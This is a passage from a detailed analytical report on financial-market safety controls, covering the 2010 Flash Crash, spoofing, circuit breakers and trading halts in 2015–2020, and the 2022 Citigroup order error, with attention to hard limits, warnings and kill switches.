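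Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders were much more likely than market makers to take the last 100 contracts on offer at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day, this speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds. When heavy selling is already pushing the price down, it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner and pushes the price further. In the published version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This means that they neither panicked nor attacked the market, but also that a strategy which does little damage on most days can do a lot during heavy selling.

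There are two reasons to treat the study with some caution. It argues that this behaviour makes it costlier for market makers to stay in the market, but its authors could not measure the cost because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. The study also does not independently support the official account, because the regulators based their description of the trigger partly on an early version of it, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

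*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), an outside study, largely supported the official account. The researchers simulated a market with two fast traders and a third participant representing everyone else. After two price steps in the same direction, a fast trader took every order at the best price and quoted one step further on. The researchers counted a move of 5% within a minute as a crash. When the third participant had an 80% chance of acting at each step, none of 100 runs crashed. At 60%, 45 did. Extra selling pressure, modelled on the fund's program, raised those figures to 2 and 54. In this model, the loss of ordinary traders mattered more than the big sale. However, the researchers chose a rule for the fast traders that pushes prices further in the direction they are already moving, so the simulation shows that such a crash is possible but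 provides little evidence of how likely one is.

Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing and said that this had contributed to the conditions behind the crash (CFTC, 2015). Sarao's program kept several very large sell orders a few price levels away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. It ran for more than two hours before prices fell. In a settlement, Sarao admitted that these orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), they made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

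The settlement links Sarao's spoofing to the imbalance, the imbalance to a loss of liquidity, and that loss, together with other events, to the fall in price, but it does not state that he caused the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. They may already have driven buyers away, but cancelling them should have made the book look less one-sided. An admission in a settlement is also weak evidence on a question of economics, because the defendant has good reasons to sign that have nothing to do with how prices form.

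Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the claim on the full order book and thought it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders that afternoon, but only deep in the book, and the best four price levels looked fairly balanced. They then measured, over 34 trading days, how the price moved in the five seconds after the balance of orders changed. Adding 2,400 sell contracts, the typical size of Sarao's orders, at the fourth to seventh levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). In the crash, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much.

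The tiny estimate does not quite settle the question, and the government's own expert had found a significant effect from such imbalances. The estimate covers five seconds, or about two minutes in a second version of the test, and most days in the sample were much calmer than the day of the crash. Two hours of large sell orders might discourage buyers in a way neither test would detect. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to orders deep in the book. Still, the evidence for a large effect is weak. The big sale and the shortage of buyers explain most of the crash, and Sarao's orders probably added little.

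The exchange had still not caught the spoofing a year later. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a May 2011 speech, CME Group's chief operating officer, Durkin, said that its staff had reviewed the crucial hour and found no evidence "whatsoever" of improper or illegal activity. Sarao later admitted to using the spoofing program aggressively on the day of the crash, and it was still running 40 minutes into that hour.

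### What the pause did

CME's pause came from a function called Stop Logic, which guards against stop-loss orders setting one another off. At about 2:45, Durkin said, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or roughly 1.2%, in half a second as several participants sold. It fell the last six points in five milliseconds, as stop-loss orders sold only about 400 contracts, worth some $22 million. That morning, the market had held $6 billion of offers to buy. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for a fraction of a millisecond, and Stop Logic halted trading.

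During the pause nobody could trade, but people and programs could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened three-quarters of a point higher and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues give a good reason why such a short pause might help. In continuous trading, a fast trader who sees the offers to buy running out sells before slower traders can, and a buyer who steps in alone may lose money to the next wave of sellers. A pause removes the advantage of speed and lets buyers' orders collect in the book, so trading restarts with many buyers present at once. The regulators also thought the pause had given traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. Five seconds isn't long for a person to reassess, so software probably accounted for much of the effect.

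The pause did not work by slowing the sell program. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterward, nearly three times as fast, yet the market still rose. This is strong evidence that the trouble at 2:45 was a lack of buyers, and that the same selling does far less damage once buyers return.

Whether the pause brought them back is less certain. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found that prices drifted down again after trading resumed and turned clearly upward only about 15 seconds later. They point to a fault in the public price feed as another possible cause. From 2:42:45, some SPY trades made away from the exchanges reached the feed late and weren't labeled as late. Old, higher prices appeared among current ones, and SPY's price seemed to jump up and down. The highest and lowest prices were more than 50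 cents apart in 878 quarter-second intervals that day. This happened at most once on each of the other 33 days in the sample. The late trades began to carry a label at 2:46:18, when the delay reached 90 seconds.

Market makers may have left because they could not tell what the right price was, and returned once they could. The researchers call this idea preliminary. Fast trading might equally have caused the reporting delays. The pause may then have helped by letting firms catch up. The evidence is mostly timing, because there was only one event and it cannot be rerun without the pause.

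The pause also failed to bring futures and stock prices back into line. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin cite an estimate by Menkveld and Yueshen that the prices of the E-mini and SPY diverged at 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and did not realign until 2:53:33. For about three minutes, buyers consistently paid more for SPY than for the equivalent futures, so an arbitrageur could have bought E-minis, sold SPY and kept the difference. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached their position limits after buying futures and selling shares during the long fall. If so, the kind of hard limit that would have saved Knight also kept buyers out of the futures market when more were needed.

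Five seconds happened to be enough in 2010, but a pause of fixed length could be too short in another crash. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a current control with a variable pause. The exchange works out the price at which trading would restart. If that price is still outside the permitted range, the exchange extends the pause by another interval, up to a maximum number of times.

### Stocks without a common halt

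Stocks traded on many exchanges, and no rule halted trading in a single stock on all of them at once. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in stocks whose prices moved sharply. According to Durkin, orders then went to other exchanges that had few offers and weaker protections. A market-wide halt existed, but it required a 10% fall, and the market fell slightly less than that.

Many trading firms had their own pauses, which shut down their systems when prices moved too far and left staff to decide whether to restart them. Staff worried that the price data were wrong, or that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave their firms with positions they had not planned. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others stopped quoting prices. Wholesale dealers, who normally fill many of small investors'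 orders from their own holdings, sent those orders to the exchanges instead.

Switching off was prudent for each firm, but when a firm does so, its offers to buy disappear while other traders' sell orders keep coming. When an exchange pauses trading, it holds back both buyers and sellers and lets them return together.

In some stocks, only stub quotes remained. These were prices such as a penny or $100,000 that market makers posted because they were required to quote at all times. Market makers never expected trades at those prices, but market orders and triggered stop-loss orders were executed at them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. CME avoided this in futures by automatically attaching a worst acceptable price to market and stop-loss orders. This simple control would have blocked the penny trades even without a halt.

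Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many came from small investors. More than 98% of the shares traded in that period changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled the trades that were 60% or more away from the earlier price, so a sale at half that price still stood. CME did not cancel or reprice any trades.

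The first remedy took effect on 10 June 2010. If any S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange halted trading in that stock for five minutes. This rule was the forerunner of Limit Up-Limit Down. Durkin objected that halting stocks one at a time in a broad fall would leave nobody sure what an index, or a fund that tracked it, was worth, because some members of the index would be halted while others were not, and the halted stocks would reopen at different times.

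## Trading halts in later crises: 2015, 2016 and 2020

Events on 24 August 2015 tested Durkin's objection to halting stocks one at a time. By then US exchanges had replaced the June 2010 rule with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. China tried its own market-wide halt in January 2016, and the US market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020.

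### A band for each stock, a halt for the market

According to a presentation by Moise (2023), the 2010 rule halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of an erroneous trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. LULD, which the exchanges began using in 2013, blocks trades outside a price band, so one mistaken order at a penny no longer halts the stock.

The band moves with a reference price, the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. Under the LULD Plan, the band extends 5% either side of that price for large companies and some exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that trade like shares, and 10% for most other stocks. Stocks at $3 or less have wider bands, and the large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

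For example, a large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If a big sale uses up every offer to buy at $23.75 or above, the remaining sellers line up at $23.75 and a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if buyers take all of those shares or the sellers cancel in time. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. With a 5% band in May 2010, nobody could have bought Accenture shares for a cent, because the band's lower limit would have been about $38.

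A band that follows the price triggers a pause only when the price falls suddenly. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average is about the price two and a half minutes earlier, so a stock has to lose nearly 2% a minute to reach a 5% band. A stock that lost 1% a minute could be down 26% after half an hour without a pause.

The market-wide halt catches slower falls if they are broad enough. It depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all US trading in stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

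The exchanges reached these numbers by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote with FINRA. They introduced the first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow had fallen 22.6% in a day. It first halted trading on 27 October 1997, for 30 minutes, when the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%. The Dow fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff thought the thresholds were far too low, since the Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%, but it did not trigger a halt in May 2010, and they lowered it to 7% in 2012.

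### August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

Before the stock market opened on Monday 24 August 2015, the E-mini fell by 5%, its limit at the time, and stopped trading until 9:30. Heavy selling then hit stocks at the open, when offers to buy are normally scarce. That morning the number of shares on offer near the best prices was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products, most of which are ETFs. These figures come from an SEC staff research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, was 7.8% below Friday's close by 9:35 and had risen past its opening price by 9:40.

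LULD triggered 1,278 pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none. A product that pauses three times in one day has reopened at least twice at a price that did not hold.

Late openings on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) may explain part of this. NYSE opened volatile stocks partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could not be sure what the unopened stocks were worth, even though other exchanges were trading them. Durkin had predicted much the same problem, although here slow openings caused it as well as halts.

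Delayed stock openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, even though Nasdaq had opened all of its stocks on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that pauses resulted from a jump in trading volume together with a withdrawal of standing offers. Funds whose prices usually moved with the S&P 500 were especially likely to pause.

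A market-wide halt would have stopped trading in the funds and their holdings at the same time, and one probably should have happened. The S&P 500 index used each stock's latest price on its main exchange, which for an unopened NYSE stock was Friday's close. The published index therefore fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% that triggers a halt, while the stocks' actual prices implied a fall of about 8%. S&P later switched to prices from all exchanges. That change probably mattered on 16 March 2020, when the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the open, before most of its stocks had opened on their main exchange.

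### January 2016: China's four-day rule

China introduced its market-wide halt after a crash in which the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% in three months. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell to the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index took about six minutes to reach the 7% threshold. On 7 January it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the open, and 7% by 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

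Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the stock market lost more than 10% over those four trading days. They note that no major economic news came out during the period, which made the rule itself a plausible cause. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

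### The magnet effect

Investors who expect a trading halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their sales push the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. When the CSI 300 was down 6%, anyone who might need cash that day had good reason to sell quickly.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens without anyone panicking. An earlier draft, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), sets out the mechanism. There are two investors, a stock that pays one dividend at the end of the day, and a riskless bond. News about the dividend arrives continuously. The investors disagree about how fast the dividend will grow, so the more optimistic one borrows from the other to buy extra stock. Trading stops for the rest of the day once

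*S*ₜ ≤ (1 − α) *S*₀

where *S*₀ is the opening price, *S*ₜ is the current price and α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07.

Without a halt, the price is an average of the values that investors put on the stock, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimist values it at $100, the pessimist values it at $90, and the optimist has 80% of the wealth. The price is then about $98. During a halt, the optimist can't sell if bad news arrives, and might be unable to repay the money borrowed to buy shares. The optimist therefore has to sell those shares before the halt. Only the pessimist can buy them, so the price at the halt is $90, however little of the wealth the pessimist owns.

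The optimist knows this in advance and starts reducing the position earlier, which makes the price lower and more volatile as it nears the threshold. Surprisingly, the effect is strongest when there are few pessimists. If the two investors were equally rich, the price would start at $95 and wouldn't have as far to fall.

The model also suggests that a regulator could choose a bad threshold in good faith. If the regulator counts how often the market fell by 5% before the halt existed, it will underestimate how often the halt will stop trading, because the halt changes how people sell.

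The draft modeled a market with no imperfections by design, so halts had little to fix. The published version's result is more mixed: halts can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is irrational speculation and how much is sensible risk sharing.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the predicted pattern in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volume rose, large falls became more likely and volatility increased at an accelerating rate, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Chen teaches. This fits the model, but a market that has already fallen 6% would probably be volatile even with no halt in prospect.

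Jian and colleagues had a better comparison, because the CSI 300 had also moved sharply when China had no halt. Using second-by-second futures data, they found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold, but only while the rule was in force. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of standing offers did not. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same, so the effect was narrower than the one in the model. The rule lasted only four trading days, so the sample is very small.

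The wider evidence is mixed. Jian and colleagues cite several studies that found no magnet effect, and most of that literature concerns limits on single stocks. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a halt may do little for trading in the halted stock but helps stop trouble spreading to other stocks in a falling market.

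Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the thresholds. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) model a market in which some investors sell today only because they fear that everyone will need cash tomorrow. A well-chosen halt limits this selling. But if a widespread need for cash is unlikely, a halt triggered by a small price drop can encourage early selling, because it limits how much investors lose by selling too soon. The researchers think this is consistent with what happened in China.

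### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States, the country's market-wide trading halt had not been triggered since 1997. The S&P 500 then fell 7% on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
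| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached 13%. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group judged that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of a halt, and quotes became steadier afterward. The World Federation of Exchanges reached a similar conclusion in its own study, although Investment Executive notes that the study also found wider gaps between buying and selling prices after the halts. Both conclusions come from exchanges or their representatives, and neither group could observe how the same days would have gone without halts.

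The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also argued that its data showed no magnet effect. The index rebounded after falling 6.07% on 11 March, short of the 7% threshold, and again on 16 March just short of the 13% threshold. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the open, after the E-mini had fallen by its 5% limit overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

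The halt of 18 March is more informative, because the market had been falling for about two hours. Quotes were more volatile than usual in the five minutes before the halt, but for most groups of securities the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level. Unlike in 2010, buyers had not disappeared. This is evidence against a severe magnet effect, but it also makes the halt look less necessary. Chen told MIT Sloan that the lack of obvious dysfunction that month could mean the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

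### Why some halts sped up selling

The halts that made things worse had a short distance between the first threshold and closure for the day.

| Episode | First halt | Closure for the day | What followed the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | Closure 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closure about 6 minutes after reopening |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closure about 1 minute after reopening |
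| US, March 2020 | 7% | 20% | No closure on any of the four days |

In China, investors knew after the first halt that a further 2% fall would lock them in overnight. In the United States in 2020, the next halt was six percentage points away and would have lasted only 15 minutes. Wide spacing and short halts both reduce what an investor loses by waiting. A few episodes in two countries can't prove that spacing was the cause, and the first thresholds differed too. Chen advises setting the threshold in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which would have meant a wider one in China than in the United States.

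Predictability has a drawback, because traders can race toward a threshold only if they know it, but it still seems worth having. After 9 March, some members of the exchanges' task force doubted that a halt so soon after the open made sense, but they came to accept it as the halts continued. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The exchanges thought practice might be one reason, along with the slower fall and the fact that every stock had already been trading. People have less to fear from a halt they have rehearsed, so the exchanges recommended that important trading firms take part in a test at least once a year.

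Reopening after a halt needs its own control. In 2020 some exchanges put a price collar on their reopening auctions. If the auction price would have fallen outside a set range, the exchange kept the auction open longer so that more orders could arrive. Exchange-traded products with this protection were less likely to hit an LULD pause in the next half hour than those without it. The comparison is rough because the products differed between exchanges. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

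Coordination between exchanges was the weakest part of the 2020 halts. CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages, so its staff listened for the news on a conference call and stopped futures by hand about a minute late, after about 4,400 more contracts had traded. The E-mini's 5% overnight limit was also a problem. Once futures reached it, nobody could tell whether stocks were about to open 5% or 9% down. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7% and began to reopen futures five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders have a futures price to go by.

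South Korea's current rules resemble the American ones, with halts at 8% and 15% and closure at 20%. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the index must stay below the first threshold for a minute to trigger a halt, and each 20-minute halt ends in a 10-minute auction. On 28 July 2026 the exchange first restricted program trading, but the market kept falling and hit the 8% threshold. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the market hit it again the next day, bringing the year's total to at least eight halts. Either 2026 was an exceptional year or the 8% threshold has become too tight for that market.

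In the United States, the gap in coverage is now at night, because LULD applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. NYSE Arca, one of NYSE's exchanges, was due to begin 23-hour trading on 6 December 2026 with temporary volatility protections, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) describes a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. with a 20% limit, four times as wide as the daytime band for a large company. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver asks for rules that coordinate stock and futures halts outside regular hours. The August 2015 selling and three of the four March 2020 halts began with falls in the E-mini before the stock market opened.

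## Citigroup, May 2022: hard blocks and dismissed warnings

An exchange can halt trading only after prices have moved, but a trading firm can stop a mistaken order before it leaves the firm. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped more than half of it, but the trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes.

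Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. Each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (FCA, 2024; PRA, 2024). Citigroup settled with both and, according to the FCA (2024), did not dispute its findings.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

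Citigroup had taken on a client's trade in futures on a worldwide share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of it by selling a basket of European shares. A tool traders used to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE accepted the size of a basket either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket contained $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

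A second fault hid the mistake. The trader checked the size in only one field, which normally multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The orders that got past PTE went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system.

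| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PTE's hard blocks refused them | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept them, because data were missing or a market was closed | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to trade, then CitiSmart suspended them automatically | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could go on trading until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

CitiSmart was using a common strategy that spreads each order over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. This schedule greatly limited the sales, though it was not meant as a safety control. CitiSmart had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted by the time the trader cancelled. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

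### Why the warnings failed

PTE put all its warnings about the basket into one pop-up with 711 lines. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The list mixed 65 notices of hard blocks with hundreds of soft warnings. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling.

The warning about the basket's total value, which was over a $100 million soft limit, should have been the most useful. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price data it showed only that the total "cannot be found".

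A correct order would probably have produced few warnings or none, because the intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock and the soft limit for a single stock was $50 million. A long list of warnings was a strong sign of a mistake, but traders had learned to expect the pop-up. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors also reported in 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate.

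The trader then clicked "OK" on a much simpler prompt, which listed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the intended sale. Poor design therefore does not explain everything. The FCA argues that well-designed pop-ups help traders pause and reflect, which may be true on average, but here a short prompt that showed the total value also failed.

### A limit that refuses and a prompt that asks

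Both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had a $4 billion limit since May 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. A second hard block refused any order above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it did not cover orders bound for CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that if it had, it would have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup put both blocks in place for these trades within 11 days of the incident.

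The hard limits London did have were very loose. PTE allowed up to $2 billion in a single stock, about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket. CitiSmart suspended orders in a stock once its price moved 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% when the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. CitiSmart suspended only eight orders.

Hard limits tend to be loose because they have to leave room for the largest trade a desk might really want. A warning can be much tighter, because the trader can override it for a genuine trade. If the trader had typed 500,000 into the wrong field, the basket would have been $3.8 billion, which Citigroup's new $4 billion limit would still accept. Catching smaller mistakes of this kind still depends on warnings.

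A warning usually goes to the person who has just made the mistake. The trader had already checked the size and seen the expected number, and an "Are you sure?" prompt gives no new information to someone who is already sure. Approval prompts for LLM agents have the same problem when users see only what they expect to see.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This could work well if software compares the two entries. If PTE had required the trader to enter the basket's value in dollars, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and PTE could have refused the order because the numbers did not match.

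CitiSmart also rejected some orders because it lacked data about them, whereas PTE let the trader continue even though missing data kept it from calculating the basket's total for its warning. When a control cannot do its calculation, the safer default is to reject the order.

Like the Goldman employee who lifted a block, some Citigroup traders could change a hard limit themselves. On a system that quotes prices to clients, they changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, according to the PRA. They did not know they needed approval.

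### How long monitoring took

Citigroup had two teams whose job was to notice a problem like this as it happened.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders goes on leave and hands over to another desk |
| 8:56:40 | The basket starts trading; 284 alerts about large orders appear within six seconds |
| 9:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the basket, after several attempts |
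| 9:31 | The second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About 1:30 p.m. | Having had no reply, the second team follows up |

The covering desk normally looked after clients' orders, so the alerts, like Knight's unread emails, went to people who did not usually act on them. When clients asked the desk why the market was falling, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. Although their own monitoring screen showed that all 284 orders came from one Citigroup trader, they learned of the firm's part in the fall only after the trader had cancelled the orders.

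The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended for sending too many messages, leaving the team with only eight. The trader found the mistake partly by luck, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly.

Faster monitoring would have helped, but few people could have stopped the sales at the intended $58 million. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so it passed that amount after roughly 35 seconds. In that time, someone would have had to read an alert, work out what it meant and cancel the right orders.

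### What the European and UK rules require

The US Market Access Rule mostly covers checks on orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers more of a trading program's life cycle. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it outside the live market, get approval from someone senior management has chosen, and set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions. Once a year, the firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice their peak trading activity from the past six months.

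While the algorithm is running, the firm must automatically block orders with unsuitable prices or an "uncommonly large" value or size, and limit the number of messages it sends. The system must also switch off a strategy after it has repeated a set number of times. A firm may still send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after its risk managers have checked that trade and a designated person has authorised it. The trader at Citigroup could override hundreds of soft warnings without anyone else's approval.

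Under the rule, both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens. Alerts must appear within five seconds, but the firm only has to act on them "as soon as possible". Citigroup's first alerts came quickly enough, but the firm failed to respond to them properly.

Finally, the firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling them all. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the rule, the firm doesn't need a single button, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders at once.

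Cancelling the orders at the exchanges would have done little if CitiSmart had kept running. Most of the unsold shares were still in parent orders inside CitiSmart, which would have continued to send child orders. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself.

Like the US rule, RTS 6 lets firms set most of the numerical limits themselves. Citigroup had a limit of $2 billion per stock, so the regulators had to show that its controls were ineffective, which is harder than showing that it had none. The case was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

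The two fines totalled £61.6 million by the Bank of England's count, more than Citigroup lost on the trades. The FCA based its share on the relevant desks' revenue since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. In effect, it fined Citigroup for nine years of not copying a control it already had. The PRA had told the firm in November 2020 that its pre-trade checks were insufficient.

### How well firms comply

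In 2024, ESMA and national regulators followed up on the May 2022 crash by reviewing firms' pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had such controls, but Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

The UK results were a little better. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Testing was weaker. Some firms tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' tests. Some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. The regulator required formal assurances of improvement from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

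This is only moderately reassuring, because the FCA mainly read the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, asked for data and held meetings. It does not report testing any firm's systems with a deliberately wrong order. At Citigroup, an outside reviewer found that the firm had tested each system separately but never followed an order through all of them. Doing so might have revealed what PTE would let through to CitiSmart.

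ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing addresses several of these failures. It says that a block is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders must not split an order to get around a limit. It also says that firms should limit both parent and child orders, and should add up the child orders to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, a check that would have stopped Knight's router.

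The briefing also covers AI, advising firms to account for the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they set their limits, and to watch for small adjustments that add up to a large, untested change. If software chooses the price, size or timing of an order, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading, subject to the rules, even when a person has to authorise the order before it goes out.

### Evidence that kill switches work

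The PRA also describes an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2021, in which staff did stop a runaway program. The firm had asked its technology team to turn off some checks in its order router that duplicated checks elsewhere. A software bug also turned off other controls, including the one that caught duplicate child orders. Four months later, while handling a client's order in one stock, the router began sending about 600 child orders a second. Citigroup's monitoring missed this because the alerts came from the control that was off.

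The exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m. A Citigroup support team got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the parent order by hand at 2:45, which stopped the child orders. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of those came after 2:27.

The stop worked, but it took 18 minutes. The PRA does not break down the delay, but cancelling the order was probably the quickest part, once staff had found the source and obtained approval. One case is too few to generalise from, but Citigroup's 2022 incident fits the same pattern. The trader needed three and a half minutes to cancel after first seeing that something was wrong.

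There is little public evidence about successful stops, partly because enforcement cases, including those under the US rule, mostly record failures. The May 2021 case is known only because the PRA listed it among Citigroup's failings. The FCA's 2025 review gives no findings on kill switches, and ESMA's briefing mentions them only in passing.

This makes it impossible to estimate how often kill switches work, how long firms usually take to use them or how often someone triggers one by mistake. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each pre-trade control is triggered. Regulators could fill much of this gap by collecting the same figures for kill switches and publishing them without naming firms.

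## The spoofing prosecutions: proving intent from a program's design

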